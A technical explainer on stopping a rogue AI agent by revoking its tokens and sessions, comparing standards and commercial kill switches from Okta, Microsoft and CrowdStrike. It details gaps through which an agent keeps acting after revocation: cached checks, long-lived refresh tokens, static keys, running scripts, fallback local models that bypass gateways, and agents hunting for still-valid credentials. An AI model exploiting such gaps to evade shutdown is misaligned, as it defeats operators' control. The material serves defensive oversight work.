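2. The identity provider ends all its own sessions for that user, withdraws the permissions of every service connected to the account and revokes the related refresh tokens.
3. It sends a signed revocation request to each service.
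4. Each service ends the user's sessions on all devices, cancels all access tokens and blocks the account until she logs in again through the identity provider.

The design is close to back-channel logout, which was still a draft, but deliberately offers fewer options. A service cannot end just one session, and offline tokens are not exempt from logout. Ghasemisharif and colleagues argued that the draft's exemption for offline tokens could let attackers keep their access, and that every extra option gives programmers another chance to make a mistake.

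This design is better than ordinary logout for stopping an agent, especially because the block in step 4 keeps the agent from logging back in with a session it has kept. An operator who isn't the user would still need a version she could start herself. The proposal depends on every service adopting it, and the researchers left even a first implementation for later work.

In 2022, Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis returned to the problem with an automated tool, described in *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On*. The tool logged in to websites through Facebook, withdrew each site's permission in Facebook's settings, and checked daily for ten days whether the old cookies still gave access to the account.

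At 470 sites, the tool could reliably tell whether it was logged in. Only 8, or 1.7%, logged the user out because of the withdrawal. Another 60 did so because their cookies had expired. The old cookies still worked after ten days at 318 sites, about two-thirds of the total. When the researchers repeated the withdrawal by hand at sites that accept Google or Apple logins, the results matched those for Facebook.

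The results show how rarely a site detects on its own that the identity provider has withdrawn access. An agent with a cookie for one of those 318 sites could have kept using the account for at least ten days after the account's owner disconnected the site in Facebook. These were also consumer sites, and the tool sent them no logout message, so the results don't measure how well back-channel logout works where a site supports it.

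## Revoking tokens that remain valid after logout

The software that sends a logout may leave the agent's tokens valid. Authlete's *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0*, documentation for software that companies use to build identity providers, warns that creating a logout token does not automatically revoke any other tokens. Developers who want to revoke those tokens must do so separately.

Refresh tokens are easier to stop because the agent has to present them to the server that issued them, and that server can refuse. South notes that long tasks may outlast their first access token, so an unattended agent will often have to return to the issuer. Access tokens are harder to stop because the agent presents them to other systems, which may never contact the issuer.

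### Why a revoked access token can keep working

Many access tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the recipient, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it. A service that receives the token checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it usually already has, and then reads the contents.

Suppose the shop agent's calendar token is self-contained and runs from 9:00 to 10:00, and the operator has the identity provider revoke it at 9:05. When the agent calls the calendar at 9:06, the call succeeds because the signature is correct, the calendar is the intended recipient, and the token has not expired. The revocation changed a record at the identity provider, but the calendar checks only the token and the key, which are unchanged. The agent can keep reading the calendar until 10:00.

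Companies accept this because local checks are fast and keep working when the issuer is down. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) write that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver validates a token entirely offline, while an online check slows every transaction. They think the online check is usually worth the delay. In their design, a user can revoke a coordinating agent's permission as an emergency stop, but this takes effect at a booking service only if the service checks for revocation.

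The alternative is a reference token, which works as a pointer to a record at the issuer. The service has to ask the issuer what the token allows. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, a published internet standard also known as RFC 7662, defines how to ask:

1. The agent calls the calendar with its access token.
2. The calendar sends the token to the issuer, along with credentials of its own.
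3. The issuer checks whether the token has expired and whether anyone has revoked it.
4. The issuer replies that the token is active, usually with details such as its permissions, or that it is inactive, normally without a reason.
5. The calendar allows or refuses the call.

If the calendar makes this check on every call, the agent's 9:06 request fails. But each call then needs an extra network request, and if the issuer is unreachable, the calendar has to either refuse everyone or accept tokens it hasn't checked.

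An agent can make hundreds of calls in a few minutes, so a service has good reason to store the issuer's answer and reuse it. But the service can then accept a token that has already been revoked. If the calendar checks the token at 9:04 and keeps the answer for five minutes, it will accept the token until 9:09, even though the token was revoked at 9:05. Richer warns of this window and suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off. Each service chooses how long to keep an answer, though never beyond the token's expiry time, so an operator needs to know the setting at every system that checks tokens this way.

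Services can also combine the two methods, because introspection works with self-contained tokens too. A stock system could check tokens locally when the agent looks up a product and check with the issuer before deleting a product. For most agents this seems a sensible compromise, since it delays only the calls that can do the most damage.

### Revoking one token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also standardised OAuth, published it as a standard in August 2013.

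The client, which is the software that obtained the token, requests revocation by sending the token to the issuer and identifying itself, normally with its own credentials. The issuer refuses the request if it did not give the token to that client.

This makes the request awkward for an emergency stop. The client is the agent's own software, so the operator needs both the agent's token and its client credentials. She can send the request herself if the agent's tokens are in a store she controls, but not if they are on a vendor's server or in the memory of a program that has stopped responding. Lodderstedt and colleagues intended the standard for applications to clean up after a user logs out or uninstalls them, and they state that it is not generally meant to counter token theft and abuse. An issuer can also cancel tokens on its own initiative, so an administrator's console at the issuer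 is often a better place to start.

The operator should submit the refresh token for revocation. An issuer that supports the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, and should be able to revoke access tokens. If it can revoke both, then revoking a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant of permission. If the operator submits only the access token, the issuer is allowed to leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's software could exchange it for a new access token seconds later.

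Revoking a self-contained token at the issuer has no effect on a service that checks the token locally. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest either short-lived access tokens or direct communication between the issuer and the service, for which no standard existed at the time. Even a service that checks tokens with the issuer may briefly accept a revoked one, because a large issuer runs many servers and the revocation may reach some later than others.

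The issuer returns the success code 200 both when it has revoked the token and when the token was invalid to begin with. A script that submits a token with a character missing can therefore get the same reply as one that has just cut the agent off. A 503 code is clearer because the client has to assume that the token still exists and try again later.

The request also covers only one grant at one issuer. The shop agent's search tool issues its own tokens, so cancelling the calendar token at the identity provider does not revoke them.

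### Revoking all of a user's tokens

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request better suited to an emergency. A security tool or identity provider sends it to the server that issues an application's tokens. The request identifies a user, for example by email address, and the sender doesn't need the tokens or the agent's credentials. Parecki works at Okta, which sells its own kill switch for agents.

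Once the server has accepted the sender's authority and found the user, it has three duties:

- It must revoke all of the user's active refresh tokens.
- It should invalidate all of the user's access tokens, where that is technically feasible.
- It must make the user authenticate again before it issues new tokens.

The refresh tokens include those with offline access, which OpenID Connect's back-channel logout normally leaves valid. Parecki gives this as one reason for a separate request. The request also works whether the user logged in through SAML or OpenID Connect. In the shop's case, the identity provider could request that the search tool revoke the refresh tokens it had issued to the employee's agent. An ordinary logout would probably leave those tokens valid.

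The main drawback is that the revocation request identifies a person, even when the operator only wants to stop an agent. If the agent uses tokens delegated by an employee, the employee also loses her own tokens for that application, and Parecki expects her to be logged out on every device. An agent with its own user account would be easier to single out. The proposal doesn't explain how to handle an agent that authenticates as a client, with no user who could log in again, and it doesn't cover static keys.

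The requirement to authenticate again may also fail to keep out an agent that controls the employee's browser, because a session still open at the identity provider could let the agent straight back in. An operator should therefore end that session before sending the request.

Someone who stole the credentials used to send revocation requests could lock out every employee. Parecki recommends credentials that allow only revocation, and a signed proof of the sender's identity that expires after five minutes.

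A response code of 204 means that the server has accepted the request and begun to revoke tokens, but some may still work at that moment, particularly if the server keeps its records in several places. The server can also return 204 without ever cancelling the access tokens, because cancelling them is only recommended. Failures are easier to recognise than under the older standard, because the server returns 404 if it can't find the user and 422 if it can't log her out.

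Parecki added an optional completion notice in the latest version. Once the server has revoked all the user's tokens and started requiring a new login, it can send a "session revoked" event to whoever requested the revocation. The two sides have to set up a connection for this in advance. A server has no standard way to advertise that it sends these notices, so the operator has to check its documentation. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a missing notice means that revocation is still under way or that the server never sends one.

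Even a completion notice describes only the server that issued the tokens. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the notice doesn't require confirmation from the gateways that accept those tokens. A gateway sits between an agent and its tools and allows or refuses each call.

For self-contained access tokens, Parecki suggests adding a Token Status List, a compressed list that the issuer publishes showing which tokens it has revoked. Services consult this list, but one with an old copy would still accept a newly revoked token, so the delay depends on how often the service updates its copy. IESG's *Last Call* (2025), a notice from the IETF's steering group, opened the final round of comments on the specification in October 2025, and it was still a draft in February 2026.

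Global Token Revocation has less official support. The IETF lists it as one person's draft with no formal standing in its standards process, and the latest version, from February 2026, expired in late August. Companies can still build it into their products, but an earlier revision renamed the field that identifies the user, so a sender and a receiver that follow different versions might not work together.

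### Telling other systems that a session has ended

The Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others when something changes about a user, device or session. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli et al., 2025) defines how systems deliver these messages. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a set of messages for the framework, including `session-revoked`. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced both as final specifications that September. Both allow for "robotic" users as well as human ones, so a message can name an agent that has its own identity.

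These messages can help with self-contained tokens. A service that checks tokens locally would otherwise have no reason to refuse the agent at 9:06. With the messages, it could keep a short list of revoked sessions and reject any token linked to them, even if the signature is correct.

Suppose the shop's identity provider sends such messages and its calendar service receives them. The calendar has to open a stream, which is a standing arrangement for delivering events, before any emergency. It asks for the types of event it can handle, and the identity provider replies with the types it will actually send. When the operator ends the employee's session, the identity provider creates an event like this one, with some names shortened:

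```json
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "jti": "e81f-70",
  "iat": 1796464805,
  "aud": "calendar",
  "txn": "incident-52",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "login.shop.example",
    "sub": "employee-4471"
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796464800,
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Agent deleting records" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub_id` field identifies whose sessions have ended. It can combine details, such as a user and a device, and the event then applies to every session that matches all of them. If the agent runs on its own machine, this could end the agent's sessions without ending those on the employee's laptop. The `event_timestamp` field records when the revocation took place, and `iat` records when the identity provider issued the message, here five seconds later. Every message about one incident can carry the same `txn` value,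 which would help the operator match the records from ten applications afterwards.

With **push** delivery, the event takes the following path:

1. The identity provider signs the event and sends it to an address that the calendar supplied when it opened the stream.
2. The calendar checks the signature, the issuer and the intended recipient.
3. It stores the event and acknowledges it.
4. It looks for the employee's sessions and does whatever its developers have programmed it to do about them.

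With **poll** delivery, the identity provider holds the event until the calendar requests it. If the calendar polls once a minute, on the minute, it receives an event from 9:05:10 at 9:06. The calendar then runs the same checks. Polling adds delay, but it suits tool servers behind a firewall and is the default if the receiver doesn't choose a method.

The event has no expiry time, whereas a logout token should normally expire within two minutes. If the calendar is offline when the operator acts, it can still use the event when it comes back online, as long as the identity provider has kept the event.

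#### What can go wrong on the way

Some streams start with no users, and the receiver has to add each one it needs events about. If nobody adds a new agent, the identity provider won't send that receiver any events about it.

A stream can also lapse. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the sender pause, disable or delete a stream after a period without activity from the receiver. On a push stream, accepting an event doesn't count as activity, so a receiver that is still accepting events may lose the stream unless it contacts the sender's management service about it. The sender should hold events while a stream is paused, though it may drop some, and it keeps none while the stream is disabled. It has to warn the receiver before pausing or disabling a stream, but someone still has to act on the warning.

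Revocations are rare, so a broken stream can look like a quiet one. The framework lets a receiver test the stream at any time by requesting a message called a verification event. An operator would benefit from having every receiver request one regularly, since she might otherwise not discover a fault until an incident.

A receiver must also discard an event if the sender has marked part of the description of the user as critical and the receiver can't process that part. This keeps the receiver from acting on the wrong session, but a very precise order may therefore have no effect at an older application.

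#### What the receiver has to do

A receiver doesn't have to end anything, which is the more serious weakness. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide how to respond, from treating an event as background information to mandatory enforcement. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define `session-revoked` as a signal that a session has been revoked, but don't require the receiver to close its own session or cancel any tokens. Parecki contrasts such signals with Global Token Revocation, a command with a defined list of expected results.

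An operator should therefore ask each vendor what its product does when it receives this event. The product might close browser sessions but leave refresh tokens valid, or revoke refresh tokens but still accept self-contained access tokens.

Another specification, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), is meant to make products more consistent by setting minimum features for senders and receivers. For example, both must support the test message, and a session revocation must include a reason for administrators. But a product can choose which uses it supports. It could comply by handling only changes in device security, so a product whose label mentions the profile may be unable to handle a revoked session. The profile is not yet final, because the working group decided in September to revise it and restart its review, according to the OpenID Foundation's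 *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a receiver gets an event but can't pass it on. They set up the open-source identity provider Keycloak, two receivers and eight gateways, with each receiver responsible for four. Keycloak pushed `session-revoked` events to both receivers. The researchers then used a network rule to block one receiver from contacting its gateways, while everything else kept working.

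The blocked receiver stored each event and returned the code 202, which indicated to Keycloak that the delivery had succeeded. The four gateways behind it still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and those calls wrote real files and database rows. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. Once the researchers removed the block and the event reached the gateways, no calls got through.

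The 50% failure rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose which gateways to cut off and how many calls each would receive. The experiment does show that an agent can keep working after a receiver has acknowledged the revocation. Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent on ten tasks, twice under each condition. When the event reached the gateways, they refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. With the same kind of fault, the agent made 344 further calls, and 145 of them changed files or data.

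### Refusing cloud credentials by issue time

The shop's agent assumed its AWS role at 9:00 with credentials valid for 12 hours. If an administrator applies AWS's policy for refusing older credentials and sets the cutoff at 9:05, AWS refuses the agent's requests once the policy takes effect, nearly 12 hours before the credentials would have expired.

The administrator doesn't need to find the credential or know how many copies exist, because a copy on another machine has the same issue time and the policy blocks it too. This helps when nobody is sure where an agent has been running.

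The policy affects everyone who uses the role. If a nightly backup took on the same role at 8:00, it also loses access until it obtains new credentials. The policy doesn't affect credentials issued after the cutoff, so an agent that can still take on the role at 9:06 will get a credential that passes the test. The administrator should therefore remove the agent's ability to take on the role before setting the cutoff.

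The same order makes sense for the other remedies, because an operator who cancels access tokens while the agent can still obtain new ones may have to cancel the new ones a minute later.

Other services could use the same method for self-contained tokens, which often contain an issue time. A calendar service, for example, would store one cutoff for each agent and refuse any token issued before it, without keeping a list of tokens. The time in a `session-revoked` event could serve as that cutoff. But the service's developers would have to build this, and the event would have to reach every server that checks tokens.

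### Comparing the remedies

The table assumes that every system involved works as intended.

| Remedy | What it reaches | Delay before the agent loses access | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token introspection (RFC 7662) | Any token that the service checks with the issuer, once someone has revoked it | None beyond the issuer's own delay if the service asks on every call; otherwise until the stored answer expires | The issuer and each service |
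| Revocation request (RFC 7009) | One refresh or access token, and often related tokens | Short for refresh tokens; self-contained access tokens may work until they expire | The issuer, and whoever holds the token and the client's credentials |
| Global Token Revocation (expired draft) | All of one user's refresh tokens at one issuer, including those with offline access; access tokens where feasible | The reply confirms only that revocation has begun; self-contained access tokens may work until they expire | Each application's token issuer |
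| `session-revoked` event by push | Whatever the receiver's developers connect to the event | Delivery time, plus the time to reach every server or gateway that enforces it | The sender, each receiver and any gateways behind it |
| `session-revoked` event by poll | The same as by push | Up to one polling interval longer | The same as by push |
| AWS cutoff by issue time | All temporary credentials for one role issued before the cutoff | Until the policy takes effect | An administrator of the AWS account |

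## What commercial agent kill switches do

Several companies sell controls for stopping an agent, so an operator may not need to build her own from logout messages and revocation requests. The products from Okta and Microsoft, which both run identity providers, block the agent's access to other systems. The product from CrowdStrike, a security company, blocks the agent's access to the language model that chooses its actions. The table describes these products as of early December 2026.

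| Product | What the operator does | What stops | What survives | What can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | Disables the agent's record, linked application and authorization server | New tokens | Existing tokens, until they expire or an administrator revokes them | An administrator, or a script the customer writes |
| Okta for AI Agents with Agent Gateway | Deactivates the agent | Requests through the gateway, usually within seconds | Access that bypasses the gateway | An administrator, or a script the customer writes |
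| Microsoft Entra | Disables the agent's identity or the blueprint behind it | New tokens, and existing tokens at some Microsoft services | Existing tokens at other services, until they expire | An administrator, or a policy that reacts to a high risk rating |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Blocks the agent's access to its model | Model calls through a connected gateway | The agent's credentials, and programs it has already started | The security team |

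### Okta's kill switch as first sold

In March, Okta advertised that its product Okta for AI Agents could instantly revoke all of a rogue agent's access tokens. The product went on sale on 30 April, and Okta described its deactivation feature as an "instant kill switch" that provides "containment across every system".

In its April datasheet, Okta (2026) made the narrower claim that manual deactivation prevents "new token requests and future authorizations". That claim doesn't cover tokens an agent already holds.

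By June, Okta had a support article that spelled out the procedure. An administrator has to disable three things by hand:

1. The agent's record in Okta.
2. The application linked to that record.
3. The authorization server that issues the agent's tokens.

The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire unless an administrator explicitly revokes them.

The article also said the switch has no automatic trigger, so neither a policy violation nor strange behaviour would set it off. Okta advised customers who wanted a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and write a procedure for their staff to follow.

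The third step can affect more than one agent. According to Okta's *Product Innovation* (2026), a single authorization server has been able to cover many MCP servers since October. Disabling that authorization server to stop one agent could therefore cut off every other agent that uses those MCP servers.

Deactivating an agent also doesn't affect its credentials, according to Okta's current help pages. If someone has copied the agent's private key, an administrator has to deactivate the matching public key separately. Okta allows this only when the agent has at least two keys, so if it has only one, the administrator must add another first. Deleting the agent removes it from Okta but not from the platform where it was built, so it may still be running there.

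### What Okta's gateway changed

Until this year, Okta mostly issued tokens and took no part in the calls an agent then made with them. Ric Smith, the company's president of products and technology, said in a broadcast interview, "Dominantly, we had not been inline" (quoted in Anthony, 2026, *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*).

Okta's Agent Gateway has been generally available since 8 October. When an agent calls a tool through it, the gateway checks the agent's identity and the user behind it, applies the company's policies, and obtains a short-lived credential for the call. The agent never holds that credential. In July, Okta (2026) said that in an emergency an administrator can block one agent at the gateway without changing any credentials or interrupting other agents.

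In December, Okta (2026) added the Runtime Kill Switch. When an administrator deactivates an agent linked to a gateway, the gateway stops accepting the agent's requests, "usually within seconds". It rejects even requests with unexpired tokens, which closes the gap in the June procedure for these agents. A reactivated agent has to authenticate again.

The gateway also logs each time it refuses an agent deactivated after its token was issued. An operator can use these entries to see whether the agent is still trying to gain access.

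Many customers may not have the new switch yet. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Okta's own notes, lists it on 2 December as in "Preview", which receives releases before Okta's production systems. The previous release took about twelve days to reach production.

The switch also covers only calls that go through the gateway. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a developer who pastes GitHub and Slack tokens into an agent's configuration. An agent with those tokens can call both services directly, and deactivating it at the gateway would not stop those calls.

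When Okta first offered the gateway for testing, it supported two kinds of connection. One was to applications that accept Cross App Access, a protocol that lets a company's identity provider control an agent's access to them. The other was to outside services such as GitHub, where Okta obtained OAuth consent and handled the resulting tokens. Neither covers the shop agent's refund key or the employee's logged-in browser. Okta for AI Agents can also keep static secrets in a vault and give them to agents on request, but an agent that has received a secret might keep a copy.

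#### Making the switch automatic

Okta's release list from June to December contains no automatic trigger based on an agent's behaviour. Customers can build one using a beta interface, documented in Okta's *AI Agent Registrations*, that lets software deactivate an agent. A monitoring system could call it whenever an alert fires. The interface requires Okta's most powerful administrator role, so the monitoring system's credentials would be a serious risk if stolen.

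Okta also lets customers set up a workflow that runs automatically when an agent's status changes. A customer could use this to carry out the second and third steps of the manual procedure as soon as someone completes the first.

More automation may come. Okta plans to add "intent-based authorization" to the gateway in 2027, which would use an agent's context and permitted tools to decide whether to allow an action. In the interview that Anthony quoted, Smith called this a hard problem. Okta has also bought Permiso Security, which detects suspicious behaviour by users and programs, but in September Okta (2026) described the companies' joint response to threats from AI identities as still to come.

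### How far Universal Logout reaches

Okta first built Universal Logout for people, and an operator can still use this version when an agent works through an employee's account. The operator opens the employee's profile and selects "Clear sessions and revoke tokens". Okta can then end the employee's access to Okta itself and to other applications configured for Universal Logout.

Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* has 16 entries with full support and 11 with partial support. Okta's catalogue has more than 8,200 integrations, so an operator shouldn't assume that a particular application is on the list.

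Full support varies by product. For PagerDuty, which alerts staff to technical faults, Okta refers customers to an operation that deletes all of a user's OAuth permissions. For Zendesk, a help-desk service, it refers them to one that deletes a session. Deleting a session may not affect an agent that uses an API key. Slack supports the feature only for its enterprise accounts. Surf, another product on the list, suspends the user until someone restores the session through Surf's console or API.

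Partial support matters most for Microsoft's products. The single Microsoft entry covers eleven items, including Microsoft 365, the Azure Portal and Power BI. For all of them, Universal Logout revokes only refresh tokens, so the user's sessions continue until the existing access tokens expire or the user signs out. An agent reading an employee's Microsoft 365 mailbox could therefore keep reading it for some time after the operator triggered Universal Logout.

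Salesforce is on the list of applications with full support, but the 2 December release notes include a fix for a bug that had stopped administrators from configuring Universal Logout for Salesforce apps.

How quickly a customer can log users out depends on its Okta subscription. When Okta extended Universal Logout to Adaptive MFA customers, it limited them to logging out three users a minute, manually, through the administrator's console. At that rate, if an agent held delegated access from 30 employees, logging them all out would take ten minutes. Customers who buy Okta's Identity Threat Protection can automate the logout and start it from other software. Okta already sells automatic logout for people, but it has not yet released a behavioural trigger for agents.

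### Disabling an agent in Microsoft Entra

In Microsoft's Entra ID, an organisation creates each agent identity from a **blueprint**. The blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to obtain tokens for its agent identities, which have no credentials of their own.

In Microsoft's system, an operator can disable a single agent identity or a blueprint, which several agents can share. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* recommends disabling the single identity when the operator wants to stop an agent from authenticating and receiving tokens but keep its record. Disabling the blueprint, using the "Disable" command on its management page, is more useful when several agents share it and the operator doesn't know which one is misbehaving.

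She could also delete the blueprint, which removes all the agent identities created from it and their user accounts. Microsoft allows 30 days to undo a deletion, but recommends disabling for temporary stops and investigations. Disabling is usually the better choice in an emergency because the agent may turn out not to have caused the problem.

Keeping credentials on the blueprint also creates a risk. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent identity associated with it, even in other organisations. Disabling one agent would not remove the attacker's access to the others.

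To stop many agents at once, an administrator can use Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules about who may obtain tokens. One policy can block whole categories of agents, including new ones, without changing their individual records. A policy can also cover every agent from one blueprint. Microsoft recommends running such policies in report-only mode first to see what they would block, so it helps to prepare an emergency policy in advance.

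Entra can also block an agent's sign-ins without waiting for an administrator. Its ID Protection service checks agents' behaviour for six types of risk, including sudden increases in sign-ins and access to unfamiliar resources. An administrator can review the results and disable the agent, or use Microsoft's policy template to block sign-ins from high-risk agents automatically.

This is closer to an automatic kill switch than Okta's current product, but it may be too slow to stop a fast agent. Microsoft describes all six detections as "offline", which means Entra detects the risk only after the event. An agent that deletes 5,000 records in two minutes could finish before Entra rated it risky.

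### Continuous Access Evaluation

For tokens that an agent already holds, Microsoft relies on Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), which works much like the `session-revoked` events described earlier. Microsoft explains the process for a user's account:

1. An administrator disables the account or makes another important change to it.
2. Entra notifies the services that take part, such as Exchange, Microsoft's email service.
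3. The user's software calls Exchange with its existing token.
4. Exchange rejects the token, although it hasn't expired, and sends the software back to Entra to authenticate again.
5. Entra refuses to issue a new token, because the account is disabled.

Microsoft calls this "near real time", though it has long documented that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service. It has also documented lifetimes of 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary access tokens and up to 28 hours for CAE tokens. The longer lifetime reduces requests to Entra, and Microsoft accepts it because a participating service can reject the token early.

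#### Which services take part

Microsoft released CAE for general use in January 2022 with Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams. It lists many combinations of service and client software as only "partially supported", including some for Exchange and SharePoint. In Power Platform, its tools for building business applications, Microsoft supports CAE only for Dataverse, the database service.

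*Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, September 2026) reviewed the coverage of Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) and found the picture "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft presents it. Its author admitted being too optimistic about CAE in the past.

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) covers programs more narrowly than people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for programs applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the API for data such as Microsoft 365 mail and files. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes the program's identity, or when Entra rates that identity as high-risk. It excludes managed identities, which Azure creates for programs running in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* also excludes third-party online applications and any application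 registered for use by several organisations.

Agent identities are a type of service principal, the identity Entra gives to applications, so these rules for programs probably apply to an agent working under its own name. An agent with its own user account may instead fall under the rules for people.

Suppose the shop's agent gets a Graph token at 9:00 and the operator disables its identity at 9:05. CAE tokens for programs last 24 hours. If the notice took the full 15 minutes, Graph would start refusing the agent at 9:20. If Graph never acted on the notice, the agent could keep reading files until 9:00 the next day, far longer than with an ordinary token. The shop's own order service isn't part of Graph, so it would accept the agent's separate token until that expired, unless the shop's developers had built their own check.

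At least one test suggests that Graph can fail to act. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a program's session that didn't behave as Microsoft's documentation said it should, even though the token's lifetime suggested that CAE was active. The tester first suspected a missing premium licence, although the documentation didn't mention needing one. A single undated test doesn't establish how common the problem is, but an operator could repeat it with a harmless agent before she needs the feature.

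### CrowdStrike's control over the model

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November as part of its Falcon Guardian product. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it blocks an agent's access to its AI models through a gateway, which can be CrowdStrike's own or another company's. The provider keeps running the model for other customers and agents.

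CrowdStrike's gateway can interrupt the exchange between an agent's software and the model, whereas Okta's can interrupt the calls between the software and its tools. The software typically works in a loop. It sends the model the task and the results so far, receives a proposed action, carries it out with whatever credentials the software has, and sends back the result.

For now, CrowdStrike's kill switch controls only an agent's route to the model, although George Kurtz, the chief executive, said that customers who deploy agents with a kill switch "stay in control". The company is still developing controls for the other places where an agent can act, namely endpoints (such as employees' computers), cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers. It plans to add a way to terminate agents on endpoints "soon" but has given no date. CrowdStrike (2026) presents the current feature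 as a foundation for that wider containment.

### Cutting off the model or cancelling credentials

Without its model, an agent can't choose another action on any connected system. The shop agent, for example, can't choose to use any of its seven credentials, including the refund key and the database password, which no logout can disable. The operator doesn't need a complete list of credentials or the cooperation of any connected system to cut off the model.

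All those credentials remain valid, however. Suppose the agent writes a script to delete old stock records and starts it at 9:04, and the operator blocks the model at 9:05. The script doesn't need the model, so it keeps deleting records through the database connection it has already opened. Anyone who has stolen a copy of the agent's tokens can also keep using them after the model is blocked.

The block also works only if every model call goes through the gateway. An agent's software might fall back on a second model, perhaps one running on the same computer. If calls to that model bypass the gateway, the agent could resume work with the same credentials.

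Cancelling an agent's credentials protects each system that rejects them from further calls, including calls from a script or a thief using the same credentials. But the model keeps running, receiving error messages and proposing new actions. An agent that loses its calendar token might try again, give up, or look for another credential that still works. It may also be able to delete files or run commands on its host computer without logging in to anything.

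An operator who can both block the model and cancel the agent's credentials should generally block the model first, because that one order stops new decisions across every system. She still has to cancel the credentials afterwards, and if a script is already deleting records, she should cut off its database access immediately.

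## How much an agent can do before access ends

An operator who has blocked the model and begun cancelling credentials still has to wait until each system refuses them. Residual access is what the agent, or a script it left running, can do in the meantime. Multiplying the speed of the calls by the length of the wait gives an estimate:

**residual calls = calls per second × seconds until refusal**

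An agent that can reach several systems can keep acting until the last one ends its access. If nine of ten systems have locked it out, it can still send all its calls to the tenth.

The time it takes to end access is measured from the operator's order, so it doesn't include the time before anyone notices the problem. If that takes ten minutes, an agent making two calls a second has already made 1,200 calls, and revocation comes too late to prevent them.

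### An example at two calls a second

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume an agent that makes two calls a second without a break.

| What gives the agent access | Time until refusal | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway that learns of the revocation within 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 4 |
| A service that caches the issuer's answer for 60 seconds | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 120 |
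| A self-contained token, which services check without asking the issuer, with 40 minutes left | 2,400 seconds | 4,800 |
| A refresh token that nobody revokes, good for 30 days | 2,592,000 seconds | 5,184,000 |
| A static key that nobody changes | No limit | No limit |

An agent with all five has unlimited residual access because of the static key. Once someone deletes the key, the refresh token allows the most access, followed by the self-contained token. This order matters when deciding what to fix, because cutting the gateway's delay from two seconds to a third of a second would prevent only three or four calls, while the refresh token would still allow five million. The refresh token's access is also unlimited if the issuer returns a new one with every exchange and each lasts another 30 days.

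Researchers have measured delays as short as those in the first row. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a component that approves or rejects agents' requests to cloud systems. The component checked for revocations every five seconds and cached each result for five seconds. The delay averaged 2.6 seconds and was 5.2 seconds at most, because a revocation can happen at any point between two checks. An agent making two calls a second could make about five calls in the average delay and about ten in the longest.

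*Optional Traps* (2026) reports an even faster cutoff. In its test, an attacking program with a valid token logged in to a decoy server, which set off an alert. A gateway refused the token within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. Everything ran on a single virtual machine, so the cutoff would probably be slower across a network of separate companies.

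Short token lifetimes help where no notice can reach the service. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that expire after about five minutes. This would reduce the 4,800 calls in the third row to at most 600, provided the issuer refuses to renew the tokens.

Two calls a second is slow for software. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted files at that rate, about 466 a second. If each deletion were a separate call, a service with a 60-second cache could allow another 28,000 deletions after access was revoked. However, one command can delete a whole folder, so there may have been far fewer calls than files.

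### How missed notices add up

The discussion so far assumes that every system eventually acts on the revocation notice. Suppose instead that an agent can reach 50 systems and each has a 99% chance of acting on the notice. If the systems succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 50 act is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the agent would keep access to at least one system in roughly two out of five emergencies.

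If each of 50 connected systems has a 99.9% chance of acting on a logout notice, all 50 will act about 95.1% of the time. For a 99% chance of ending access to all of them, each system could miss only about one notice in 5,000.

An agent can still do a lot if one system is slow to end its access. If 49 systems refuse the agent within two seconds but the fiftieth accepts its token for another 40 minutes, the agent can make 4,800 calls to that system at two calls per second.

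The calculation also assumes that every system can receive the notice. If any service accepts a static key and has no connection to the identity provider, it cannot act on the notice, so the chance of complete success is zero.

Systems that share a component do not fail independently. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, one blocked receiver left all four gateways behind it open. A fault at the identity provider could stop the notice from reaching any of the 50 systems, and a bug in a widely used login library could affect every application built with it.

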